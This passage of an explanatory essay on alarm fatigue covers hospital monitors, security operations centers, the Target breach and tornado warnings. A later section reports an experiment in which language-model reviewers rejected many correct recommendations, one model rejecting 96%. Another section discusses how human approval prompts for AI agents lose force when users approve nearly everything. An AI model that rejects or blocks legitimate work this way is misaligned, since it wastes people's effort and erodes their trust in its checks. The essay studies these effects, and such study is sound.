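| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.5 min |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 25.0 min | 7.7 min |
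| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 44.6 min | 11.5 min |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 63.8 min | 15.6 min |

In intensive care, responses became slower at each higher level of alarm exposure. On the ward, the median response time did not rise steadily and was shortest after 80 or more alarms, but the slowest responses became much slower, which raised the modeled times. In both units, modeled response times differed clearly between the lowest exposure level and each of the two higher levels, but the difference between the middle and highest levels could have been due to chance.

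These results are consistent with alarm fatigue, but an observational study can't establish that the earlier alarms caused the delays. The sample was too small to adjust for how ill the child was or how busy the nurse was. A nurse may be slow to reach one patient because another is deteriorating. She may also reasonably discount an alarm because she knows why the monitor keeps going off, for example if she has just seen the baby kicking at the sensor.

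Causation could also run the other way. If a sensor comes loose while the nurse is busy elsewhere, the monitor may go off thirty times before she arrives. Her absence then causes both the high count and the long response time, and the response time for all of those alarms ends when she arrives. Bonafide and colleagues compared alarms within each nurse's session, which addresses the possibility that slower nurses happened to have patients with more alarms, but not the possibility that a nurse's absence increased the number of alarms.

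The nurses also knew they were on camera, and four of the 36 said this made them respond faster. The researchers filmed only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., and they deliberately approached nurses whose patients had the most alarms. They excluded one child from the analysis whose monitor produced 1,430 alarms in five hours, or about one every 13 seconds.

Paine and colleagues found only one other study that compared nurses' response times with the number of alarms. On an adult ward, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues (2013) found that nurses took about 58 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and about 45 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. The difference was small and barely statistically significant. Response time was not associated with the number of *false* alarms, which suggests that these nurses were slowed by overload from the number of alarms rather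 than by a loss of belief in them.

Research on computerized drug alerts, which warn doctors of possible problems with prescriptions, helps somewhat to separate the effects of volume and repetition. Ancker and colleagues distinguished overload from desensitization and found that clinicians accepted fewer alerts as they received more of them, particularly when more were repeats for the same patient. How much other work the clinicians had did not seem to matter. Repeated alerts, like the eightieth alarm from one child's monitor, add to the volume but provide no new information, so overriding them can be sensible.

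### The larger study of 2017

Bonafide and colleagues then repeated the work on a larger scale, in one medical unit of the same hospital. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* describes 551 hours of video of 100 children and 38 nurses. This was enough to examine several explanations at once. Fewer than 1% of the alarms were actionable, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a summary from a US government site on patient safety. The response time, as a median adjusted for other factors, was a little over 10 minutes. (AHRQ PSNet calls this figure a mean, and the hospital's own summary gives an average of seven minutes.)

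For actionable alarms, the average was under one minute.

The hospital lists the conditions under which nurses responded faster:

- The alarm was for a potentially fatal heart rhythm.
- The child was on the service for patients with complex conditions.
- An earlier alarm from the same child had required a response.
- No family member was at the bedside.
- The nurse had only one patient.
- The nurse had less than a year of experience.

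Responses also became slower with each hour of the shift.

The larger study did not reproduce the 2015 association between the number of recent nonactionable alarms and response times, which makes it more likely that workload or some other factor had produced it. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the researchers still thought high rates of nonactionable alarms might be responsible for slow responses. They could be right if the effect builds up over years rather than hours. New nurses' faster responses fit that idea, since they have had less time to learn that most alarms need no action. But they may also respond faster because they are less able to judge which alarms matter, or more anxious about getting one wrong.

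Most of the other conditions are reasonable clues to danger. A child with a complex illness is more likely to be in trouble, and a parent at the bedside can call for help. Nurses also respond faster to a monitor that has recently been right, which is the reverse of the cry-wolf effect. Bonafide and colleagues predicted this in 2015 but had recorded too few emergencies to test it.

### Whether nurses ignore the right alarms

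If nurses reach actionable alarms in under a minute and leave the rest for ten minutes, their long average response time mostly reflects good judgment. The Philadelphia researchers similarly concluded that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would be important. If so, much of what observers call alarm fatigue is nurses choosing to delay responding to alarms they expect to be unimportant.

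Nurses' own explanations support this. For *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), observers followed nine nurses at another large children's hospital and asked them to think aloud whenever they noticed an alarm. The nurses noticed 45 alarms while outside the patient's room and went to check 15 of them. They usually gave a reason for not checking the other 30, such as that the alarm had stopped almost at once, a colleague was with the child, or they had just examined the child. Unlike students who match probabilities, these nurses used information that the monitor didn't have. Only 14 of the 207 responses recorded in or out of the room involved treatment, such as suctioning or a change in oxygen.

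A rough calculation shows why nurses have to choose which alarms to check. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* recorded 8.8 alarms per patient per hour. A nurse with three monitored patients, the most in the study, would get about 26 an hour. If each check took two minutes, she would spend 53 minutes of every hour checking alarms. Under the cost-loss rule, a single alarm with a 1% chance of being an emergency is well worth a two-minute check, but checking all 26 is not, because the nurse would have to give up most of the other care her patients need.

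The neglect may be less well judged than it looks, for three reasons. First, the nurses' explanations cover only alarms they noticed. In the sessions with complete records, observers recorded 175 responses to 483 alarms (36%). Nobody knows how many of the other alarms the nurses heard and dismissed without comment, and how many they never heard. On two occasions, a nurse with several monitored patients said that she would not hear the others' alarms from inside one patient's room.

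Second, the observers did not check whether the nurses were right. No child needed a transfer to intensive care during the study, but 61 patient-hours is far too few to expect many emergencies. Some of the clues are also questionable. In three observations, nurses relied on parents to call them if something was wrong, though hospitals rarely train parents for this.

The third reason is that a quick response may have helped to make an alarm count as actionable, which would shorten the one-minute average for actionable alarms. If the reviewers in 2017 used the definition from 2015, an alarm was actionable when it led to treatment or should have. Suppose a child's oxygen level drops and recovers by itself after three minutes. A nurse who arrives within 30 seconds may give oxygen, which makes the alarm actionable. If the nurse arrives after ten minutes, the child looks healthy, and the reviewers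 may class the alarm as nonactionable, although they could catch some of these cases on video. An average over so few alarms could also hide one very late response, which can kill a patient.

### Deaths

Drew and colleagues describe one such death, which became public in 2010. A patient's monitor at a prestigious American hospital gave several low heart rate alarms before the patient went into cardiac arrest, but none of the staff on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that this was a sign of alarm fatigue, which had contributed to the death. Selective judgment can't explain a case like this, because a nurse can't weigh an alarm without registering it.

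Other patients died after staff turned alarms off. Drew and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration and an association for medical instruments had both warned about this. A nurse who silences an unreliable alarm also silences any true alarms, and colleagues on the next shift may assume that the quiet monitor means the patient is well. False alarms then damage nurses' reliance on silence as well as their compliance with alarms, though by a different route from the one laboratory researchers debate.

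In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued a safety alert about alarms. It named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in alarm-related "sentinel events", the Commission's term for cases of death or serious harm that call for an immediate investigation. The following year the Commission made alarm safety one of its national goals, and it gave hospitals until 2016 to adopt policies for managing alarms.

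The evidence behind these measures shows that alarm fatigue can kill patients, but not how often. Paine and colleagues observe that the case for making alarms a national priority rested largely on anecdotes, databases of reported incidents and small studies. These databases contain only the events that hospitals noticed and chose to report, and they do not count the alarms that nurses answered in time. Investigators also assign causes after they know that the patient died. If the unit was noisy, they can easily blame alarm fatigue for an unanswered alarm, even if the more immediate cause was that one nurse had too many patients.

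### What happens when hospitals reduce alarms

The simplest way for hospitals to reduce the number of alarms is to widen the limits that trigger them. In a randomized trial reviewed by Paine and colleagues, lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 85% for patients recovering from surgery produced 61% fewer alarms. However, the patients with the lower limit had significantly more true episodes of low oxygen. Presumably some of the alarms that the change removed would have prompted staff to act before the level fell further.

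Another method is to delay the alarm to see whether the problem goes away. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, published in March 2026, examined 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit. It found that 87% lasted 30 seconds or less, and many only two seconds, so even a short delay would have eliminated many of them. When the researchers in the randomized trial recalculated their data with a 15-second delay, the reduction was about as large as from the lower limit, but staff would have learned later about sudden, severe drops in oxygen.

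Better contact between the patient and the sensor improves the signal, so it can reduce false alarms without changing the alarm threshold and risking missed emergencies. Some hospitals have tried changing the chest electrodes every day or using disposable wires. In their review, Paine and colleagues considered these measures, along with wider alarm limits and alarm delays, promising but unproven. Only two of the eight studies of remedies were true experiments, and most hospitals had introduced several changes at once, so nobody could tell which one had worked. For example, one children's unit combined wider limits and delays with fresh electrodes and earlier removal of monitors from children who no longer needed them. It reported fewer alarms and no missed emergencies, but did not test whether the reduction was statistically significant.

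Fewer alarms should help patients only if nurses then respond better or have more time for other care, and the evidence that they do is poor. A program at Harlem Hospital Center in New York reduced alarms in intensive care but did not speed up responses, according to MDedge's *Alarm reductions don’t improve ICU response times*, a 2017 report from a medical conference. A physician who commented on the results for MDedge noted that response had become significantly worse. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve Alarm Fatigue in an Intensive Care Unit* reports that new default settings and staff training reduced logged alarms by 24%, from 64,500 to 49,319, in a unit for heart and transplant patients, but concludes that these changes were not enough to improve alarm fatigue. Only 24 nurses answered the surveys both before and after the change, so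 the study could have missed a modest improvement.

*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that effective responses rose from 39% to 47% after intensive care nurses received a manual on handling alarms. A response was effective if the nurse checked the alarm and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Because the figures compare responses before and after the manual, other changes in the units may account for some of the gain.

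One hospital that monitored all patients on a ward, with wide alarm limits and alarm delays, reported fewer emergency rescues and fewer transfers to intensive care. These improvements may have resulted from the additional monitoring rather than from fewer alarms. None of these projects established that reducing alarms saves lives.

Reducing alarms may have had a disappointing effect on response times because it gave nurses almost no new reason to believe the alarms that remained. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 alarms on a ward are actionable. Cutting alarms by 24%, by removing only nonactionable ones, would leave 760 and raise the actionable share from 1% to 1.3%. Even a 61% cut would raise it only to 2.6%. In the laboratory, Getty and colleagues found that people still responded quickly when 39% of alarms were true. To reach that figure, the ward would have to eliminate 97% of its alarms without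 losing an actionable one. Smaller cuts can still relieve overload.

Nurses may also take a long time to notice an improvement. Afua Kunadu, who presented the Harlem results, said it could take years to recondition clinicians to treat alarms as calls for action. In the online forecasting experiment, participants still discounted warnings several rounds after false alarms, and a nurse with ten years' experience has heard hundreds of thousands of alarms. If Kunadu is right, a trial that measures response times a few months after the change will find little benefit even if the remedy eventually works.

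## Security operations centers and ignored breach warnings

A security operations center is a team that watches an organization's computers for intruders. Like hospital nurses, its analysts get many more alarms than they can investigate, and few of the alarms need action. Unlike nurses, analysts face opponents who disguise their activity as something routine. So when analysts learn to skip a kind of alarm because it is usually harmless, an intruder who sets it off has a good chance of going unnoticed.

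### How an alert reaches an analyst

Detection tools compare network activity with rules and with signatures, which are patterns typical of known attacks, and produce an alert for each match. A central system collects the alerts along with logs from other machines, and combines related ones into alarms for the analysts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labor, in which tier 1 analysts sort the incoming alerts, tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and tier 3 analysts look for hidden threats.

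Security software filters out almost all recorded activity before a person sees it. The US retailer Target's systems logged more than a billion activities on an average day, according to testimony by John Mulligan, then its chief financial officer, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015). Software narrowed these to a few hundred events for the analysts, who opened dozens of cases.

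Analysts need to know a network well to tell attacks from harmless activity. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), an analyst describes how the team noticed a huge amount of unusual network traffic, which came from a new security tool that someone had installed without telling them. The networking team at the next desks didn't know what it was either. Another interviewee, an engineer at a company that monitors customers' networks under contract, said that most analysts are afraid not to report an alarm to the customer, so they report many to be safe. This lowers the threshold for reporting and leaves the customer to deal with the false alarms.

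### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the base-rate formula to a hypothetical site with a few dozen computers and a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so intruders accounted for 20 of the million records. A detector that catches all 20 but also flags one harmless record in 1,000 produces about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are true. For two thirds of its alarms to be true, it can flag no more than one harmless record in 100,000.

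At that false alarm rate, 58% of the alarms would be true even if the detector caught only 70% of the intruders' records. Axelsson doubted that real detectors could catch even 50% to 70% of them at such a low false alarm rate. He also believed that a security officer whose alarms were mostly false would soon learn to ignore all of them, even when there were few enough to investigate. He did not test this, but he mentioned old advice to defeat burglar alarms in the daytime, when the guards are used to false alarms.

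His numbers were guesses, but later evidence points the same way. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement at one large operations center, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

Ignoring alerts at those odds could be reasonable. If each alert takes five minutes to check, finding one linked to an attack takes 10,000 checks, or 833 hours, which costs about $42,000 at $50 an hour. IBM, which itself sells security services, puts the average cost of a breach at $4.88 million. By the cost-loss rule, checking every alert is worthwhile only if at least one in 120 of those attacks would otherwise have become a breach of average size. Many attacks fail anyway, so it isn't obvious that checking meets that threshold. Few teams have 833 hours to spend on finding each attack.

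### The Target breach of 2013

Target's analysts had warnings of one of the largest thefts of card data in the United States while it was under way. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), the intruders apparently got in with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor, which had access to Target's network for billing. They then installed software on the payment terminals in US stores to copy card data as customers paid.

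| Date in 2013 | What the intruders did | Warnings and response |
|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Entered the network | None reported |
| About November 28 | Were trying out their software on a few terminals | Symantec antivirus software detected malicious behavior on a server |
| November 30 | Installed software on the same server to send the data out | FireEye, an intrusion detection system, sent urgent alerts |
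| December 2–3 | Installed updated versions and began sending data out | FireEye sent more alerts |
| December 12 | Were still sending data out | The Justice Department told Target about suspicious card activity |
| December 15 | Lost their access | Target confirmed the breach and removed most of the malware |

FireEye could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had not allowed it. The data began to leave about two days after the first FireEye alerts, so the team had some time to act. Alahmadi and colleagues, relying on a press account, write that analysts in Bangalore noticed the alarm and passed it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

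The intruders stole about 40 million card numbers and the names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses of up to 70 million customers. The committee's staff added the two figures to get "as many as 110 million" people. Mulligan testified that at least 12 million people were in both groups, so the total was at most 98 million.

The dates and losses are fairly well established. Most of the detail about the alerts comes from one *Bloomberg Businessweek* investigation, because the committee's staff worked from press reports and outside analyses while Target's own investigation was still going on. Mulligan confirmed the main point, that Target's systems had detected some of the intruders' activity and its security staff had evaluated it.

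Alarm fatigue is only a possible explanation for the analysts' inaction. The committee's staff wrote only that analysts could have taken the FireEye alert for a false positive "if the system was frequently alarming", and they cited no count of its earlier alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues likewise say only that the alarm might have met with skepticism.

Other explanations fit the same facts. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", which told analysts nothing about what the software did or how much damage it could do. Target had installed FireEye only months before, so the team had had little time to grow tired of it, though they could have brought their distrust from older tools. If analysts did evaluate the activity, as Mulligan said, then at least some of the warnings were not lost in the crowd. Somebody looked at them and made the wrong decision. (He had an interest in saying so,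 since "evaluated" sounds better than "ignored".)

False alarms may have weakened Target's defenses earlier, when the company decided against automatic deletion of malware. Alahmadi and colleagues explain that most operations centers avoid automated responses because their tools raise so many false alarms, and acting on one could disrupt the business. If Target had the same reason, false alarms were why its defense depended on someone reading and believing a warning.

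### What analysts call a false positive

Security analysts often use "false positive" for alerts that are not false alarms in the ordinary sense. Alahmadi and colleagues first surveyed 20 operations center workers online. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently raise false positives and two disagreed, while respondents were about evenly divided on whether the tools frequently miss attacks. One respondent said one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

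The researchers then interviewed 21 people from seven centers, five of them in the UK. The "99%" in their title is an estimate by one lead analyst, who said that 99% of his center's alarms were false positives but "we still have to look at them".

When the researchers asked what people meant by a false positive, many of the examples were correct alerts with a legitimate explanation, which one interviewee called benign triggers. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java, a common software platform, correctly finds them all over a company that has decided to keep using them, so the alerts lead to no action. Hospital monitors similarly sound alarms for heart rates that are measured correctly but need no treatment. The Java alerts even identify a real danger, since an intruder can exploit old software, but the company has accepted the risk.

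Other alerts come from carelessly written rules. One center had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". The same phrase is a database command for deleting a table of data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The analysts couldn't turn the rule off because it might one day catch a real attack.

Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% are benign triggers rather than errors by the tools. If so, a more accurate detector would do little good. Analysts would gain more from knowing which old software the company has approved and which machines staff have recently changed. But the researchers did not classify any alerts themselves, and the conclusion rests largely on what interviewees remembered. The sample also wasn't random, because they recruited through senior managers, who passed the request to their staff. They acknowledge that an earlier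 interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem.

Companies that sell security software publish much more precise figures. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, repeat as plain fact that an average team gets 4,484 alerts a day, can't deal with 67% of them, and reports that 83% are false positives. All three figures come from a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, which sells threat detection tools and profits if customers believe their present tools raise too many false alarms. *SOC Teams*, a Dark Reading news report on a Vectra survey, relies on a Vectra vice president to explain the results.

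The numbers are hard to interpret, although the seller's interest doesn't make them wrong. If teams don't investigate two thirds of their alerts, they can't know how many of those were false. The 83% is therefore a perceived false alarm ratio, and it probably includes many benign triggers.

### What AI triage can and can't fix

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed research from 2015 to 2026 on using AI to sort alerts after detection tools raise them. The 87 core studies they found cover four tasks. Filtering removes alerts that are probably harmless before analysts see them, and prioritization ranks the rest. Correlation groups alerts that may belong to the same attack. Language models summarize incidents, draft response plans and answer analysts' questions.

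Researchers tried only a few of these systems in a working operations center and tested most of the others on public benchmark data or simulated attacks. Ndichu and colleagues find comparatively little evidence that the systems stay effective in real centers, where the network and the attacks change over time. According to Conklin and colleagues, the one long-term study of analysts working with language models in a live center found that the analysts used the models to understand alerts and gather context, not to make the final decision.

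Filtering may reduce errors overall, or it may only trade false alarms for missed attacks. A filter leaves the detector unchanged and decides which alerts to hide, so analysts never get a chance to catch a true alert that it hides. To reduce both kinds of error, the filter needs better evidence than the detector had. Benign triggers are a promising target, since a record of how analysts resolved the last 500 Java alerts contains information that the original rule lacked. A filter can be tested by holding the share of missed attacks fixed and measuring how much of the queue it removes, using alerts from a later period than the ones it learned from. Ndichu and colleagues recommend a test of this kind.

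Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, show how adjusting the alert threshold can trade missed attacks for false alarms without changing the detector. They set the threshold from the relative costs of the two errors. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, an analyst should escalate any alert with at least a 1 in 11 chance of being an attack, or about 9%. In their simulation, this threshold produces a much lower total cost than the usual 50% threshold or the 70% threshold used by an overconfident analyst.

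This is good advice if the costs are right, but it leads to more false alarms as well as fewer misses. The researchers also correct the detector's probabilities, but this hardly changes how it ranks alerts. The simulated analysts follow fixed rules and respond to the thousandth false alarm exactly as they did to the first, so the simulation cannot show a cry-wolf effect. The researchers also add a safety rule to escalate any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%, but a 9% threshold already catches all of these.

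### False alarms by AI reviewers

Organizations also use language models to check the work of other language models. Such a reviewer raises a false alarm when it rejects correct work, and somebody has to look at the work again.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave five language models 19 reviewing tasks built from real restaurant reviews. In each task, an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several criteria, such as price, food and service. The recommendation either met them all or broke exactly one, and the evidence always included a customer review that exposed the fault. Each model judged every recommendation without any explanation of how the assistant had reached it, with a short explanation, and with step-by-step explanations in which the assistant claimed to have checked every criterion. The researchers wrote these explanations from templates,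 so they aren't a record of any model's actual reasoning.

A common worry is that a confident account will make the reviewer careless. Here it made some reviewers more suspicious. When the evidence did not show which restaurant each customer review was about, a detailed account cut misses from 1.4% to 0% but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. For 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the result is:

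| | No account | Detailed account |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed recommendations accepted | 7 | 0 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 195 | 300 |
| Total cost if both errors cost 1 | 202 | 300 |

The detailed account prevents seven misses but adds 105 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

The break-even ratio of 15 is uncertain because the 1.4% amounts to about four misses in 285 judgments, and two more or two fewer would change the ratio considerably. It also assumes that half of all work is flawed. If a share p is flawed, the ratio is 15(1−p)/p. If one recommendation in ten is flawed, a miss has to be 135 times as bad as a false alarm to break even, and about five in six of the reviewer's rejections would be wrong. This is the problem Axelsson described, with a much higher false alarm rate.

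The models also differed widely, which the average doesn't show. With the most elaborate account, Alibaba's Qwen model rejected 96% of correct recommendations, up from 58% with no account. Two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models rose by only 8 and 11 points, which could be due to chance. Qwen was also about as confident when it wrongly rejected an answer as when it correctly accepted one, so its confidence couldn't be used to identify the false alarms.

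As with benign triggers, missing context caused many of the errors. About 60% of the false alarms included a complaint that it was unclear which restaurant a piece of evidence described. Simply labeling the evidence eliminated this complaint and, with the most elaborate account, cut Qwen's false alarm rate from 96% to 65%. Even with labels, however, the three susceptible models raised more false alarms as the accounts became more detailed. The experiment also provides little information about mistakes that are hard to find, because the evidence of a fault was always on the page.

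### Approval prompts for AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, often ask a person for permission before they run a command or change a file. If an approval prompt depends only on the type of action, and not on signs that the particular action is harmful, it is an alarm with a very low threshold. Suppose an agent asks 100 times a day and one request in 2,000 is harmful. The user will see a harmful request about once every 20 days, and would be right 99.95% of the time by approving everything without reading it.

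A high approval rate therefore doesn't show that users have stopped paying attention, because a user who reads every prompt carefully would also approve 1,999 of those 2,000 requests. Distinguishing careful users from inattentive ones would require inserting requests that users should refuse and counting how many they refuse.

Handing the prompts to an AI reviewer would help only if it rarely rejected harmless actions. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the models rejected 39 of every 100 harmless actions when they saw no account. If a reviewer did the same and passed each rejected action to the user, those 39 actions would still interrupt someone.

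Conklin and colleagues propose varying the amount of human review. They consider a submarine, where a technician has to review an AI system's findings about possible intrusions while helping to operate the boat's combat systems. Some alerts call for repairs the crew can't make at sea, and others never clear because they result from how the system was installed. The proposed software would estimate the risk of each finding and use data such as depth and the number of nearby vessels to estimate how busy the crew is. It would then log the finding without human review, ask the technician to check the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning or all of it, or send the case to experts ashore if the boat can communicate.

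A technician who sees the software handle most cases may start approving the rest without thought. Conklin and colleagues would therefore keep every automatically handled case for later audit and require human review of a sample at regular intervals, even when the software hasn't flagged it. They have not yet tested whether the boat's data can predict when a technician's judgment will get worse, and they say that if it can't, their system would be no better than ordinary sorting by risk.

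## Tornado warnings, false alarms and deaths

A household in a tornado-prone part of the United States gets only a few tornado warnings a year, so overload can't explain why it would ignore one. The remaining explanations are distrust and reasoned neglect. Tornadoes also kill enough people for researchers to look for a cry-wolf effect in death counts as well as in self-reports.

### How the Weather Service issues and scores warnings

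Forecasters at local National Weather Service offices issue a tornado warning when radar, spotter reports and other evidence suggest that a tornado has formed or soon will. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) explains that each warning names an area and a period, and that the official advice is to take shelter at once. If no tornado touches down in that area during that period, the Service records a false alarm. It doesn't tell the public that the warning was false, or why, so residents have to judge for themselves.

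Until October 2007 the warnings covered whole counties. A tornado in one corner of a county made the warning a hit, even though most of the people who had sheltered were never near it. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* puts the time that Americans spent under county warnings at 234 million person-hours a year between 1996 and 2004. Since then forecasters have drawn a smaller area around each storm. Cho and Kurdzo (2019), in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, found that the average warned area shrank to about 40% of its former size. With the same number of warnings, the average resident would come under one 60% less often, although the official false alarm ratio need not fall at all. (Residents would notice less of a difference where the local authorities still sound every siren in the county.)

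The scoring changed at the same time. The Service now scores each tornado by the share of its minutes that a warning covered, then averages the scores over all tornadoes, whether they lasted one minute or sixty. Brooks and Correia point out that missing a one-minute tornado therefore lowers the average more than missing half of a long one. The official lead time, which is the average notice people get, includes a zero for every tornado without a warning, so it can fall because warnings come later or because fewer tornadoes get a warning.

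In 2016, the last year in Brooks and Correia's series, 64% of tornadoes had a warning before they touched down or while they were on the ground. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* gives a false alarm ratio of 70% for 2015.

### Deaths where false alarms are common

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter noted in *The societal impact of the tornado warning process* (2008) that many people believed in a "false alarm problem" on little evidence. To test for one, their *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) used records of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They matched each tornado with the recent false alarm ratio of the area where it struck, trying several definitions of the area and several lengths of time. They then used a regression to estimate how casualties varied with the ratio, controlling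 for other factors. According to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), these factors included the tornado's strength, how often tornadoes occurred and how far in advance the warning came.

Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the local false-alarm ratio, roughly how far a typical area's ratio is from the average, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The effect appeared under every definition of the local ratio that Simmons and Sutter used. They also estimated that the fall in the national ratio over the period had reduced deaths by 4% to 11% and injuries by 4% to 13%.

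Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and lead time had effects of about the same size on casualties. They concluded that the Service could not reduce casualties by issuing fewer warnings and missing more tornadoes, or by issuing more warnings and raising more false alarms.

The effect is large, but the data do not record whether people heard a warning and ignored it. Simmons and Sutter inferred that behavior from the casualties. Any local condition that raises both false alarms and deaths could produce the same pattern if the regression did not fully account for it.

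Housing is one such condition. Most American tornado deaths have occurred in the Southeast, partly because so many people there live in mobile homes, as Lim and colleagues note. Mobile homes give little protection, so residents who believe a warning still have to reach a sturdier building within minutes. The Southeast also gets many weak, short-lived tornadoes, which are hard to forecast. If that leads to more false alarms, the region will have a high false alarm ratio and many deaths even if everyone responds to every warning.

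Darkness may have a similar effect. Krocak and colleagues (2021) write that night tornadoes are more likely to go unwarned, because forecasters lack sightings to confirm them, and that they make up a larger share of tornadoes in the Southeast. Night can also inflate the official false-alarm ratio. The Service counts a warning as false when it can't confirm a tornado, so a correct warning may be recorded as a false alarm if the tornado is brief and crosses woodland at 3 a.m. People are also asleep indoors at that hour, often in buildings weaker than their workplaces.

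Sutter (2012) reported that casualties also differ systematically between television markets, and that fewer people die where stations put more resources into weather coverage. A regression that leaves out such differences could wrongly attribute their effects to false alarms.

Some of the bias may instead hide part of a real cry-wolf effect. Cho and Kurdzo cite an earlier study that found lower false alarm ratios in places more than about 150 km from a radar, and they suggest that forecasters may hesitate to warn where they know their radar coverage is poor. Such places would have few false alarms but many missed tornadoes, which would make areas with a low ratio look more dangerous than they otherwise would.

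The casualty study is a good reason to take the cry-wolf effect seriously, but its estimate of the effect's size, 12% to 29%, is uncertain. Researchers have to ask people in these places to find out whether they ignore warnings.

### What residents say they believe and do

Trainor and colleagues telephoned people within a few weeks of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. They completed 804 interviews, a response rate of 11%. Women made up 66% of the sample, compared with 51% of the population in the counties where respondents lived, and people over 65 made up 31%, compared with 13%. Respondents rated how often false alarms occurred in their area on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10. They also said whether they had done anything to protect themselves in the recent event, such as taking shelter or looking for more information.

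Almost 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2, although most of the areas had an official false alarm ratio above 50%. People in counties with higher ratios did not give clearly higher ratings once the researchers accounted for other factors. Trust in local weather broadcasters and forecasters predicted the ratings better than the ratio did, and people who trusted them reported fewer false alarms.

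The official false alarm ratio nevertheless predicted what people did. For each 10-point increase in a county's ratio, the odds that a resident took any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. Residents' beliefs about how often false alarms occurred made no clear difference. Trainor and colleagues thought their study provided the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between the official ratio and protective behavior, but they urged significant caution in interpreting it.

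The caution is justified. The 804 people came from only 17 counties, so the ratio had at most 17 different values, and any other difference between those counties could explain the result. The analysis did not adjust for storm strength, although the events ranged from violent tornadoes to warnings with no tornado. Worse, each county's ratio covered three years, including the year of the event. A false alarm in Tulsa therefore raised Tulsa's ratio and also gave its residents less reason to shelter that day. Some of the association may come from this overlap rather than from earlier false alarms.

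Lim and colleagues surveyed a much larger sample, 4,162 adults in twelve southeastern states, whom a survey company recruited online in the summer of 2016. About a quarter lived in mobile homes. The researchers used zip codes to match each respondent with their county's false alarm ratio over the previous five years. Respondents estimated on a scale from 0 to 100 how frequent false alarms were, and said whether they had taken physical action after an alert, such as collecting supplies or going to a safe place.

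People's average estimate of false alarm frequency was 39, while the average official false alarm ratio was about 87%, and the two were essentially uncorrelated. Neither the official ratio nor the number of warnings in the county predicted whether people had acted. People who thought false alarms were *more* frequent were slightly more likely to have acted, with odds about 0.8% higher for each point on the scale. Lim and colleagues concluded that fears of a complacent public may be overblown, and that undecided forecasters should issue the warning.

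The survey found no effect of the official false alarm ratio, but this is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false, and most of the others lived in counties with high ratios too, so the survey could only compare high ratios with slightly higher ones. Counties also averaged fewer than 13 warnings in five years. With 12 warnings, one more tornado changes the ratio by about eight percentage points, so chance accounts for much of the variation between counties.

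The positive link between perceived false alarms and action may come from the wording of the question. Respondents reported how *frequent* false alarms were, and someone who gets many warnings could reasonably give a high answer, whatever share came true. That person also has more occasions to act and perhaps more interest in the weather. If respondents had been thinking of the share of warnings that were false, those who gave high figures should have rated the alerts as less accurate, but the two answers were almost unrelated.

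Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, reached a different result with a different measure. A 2013 conference abstract by the same team describes a September 2012 internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions, matched with Weather Service records. People who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take protective action after a hypothetical warning. Perceptions of accuracy depended partly on the actual local record, and also on knowledge and demographic characteristics. These are the steps the cry-wolf effect requires, but the survey measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. The errors also included missed tornadoes, which could reduce trust as much as false alarms do.

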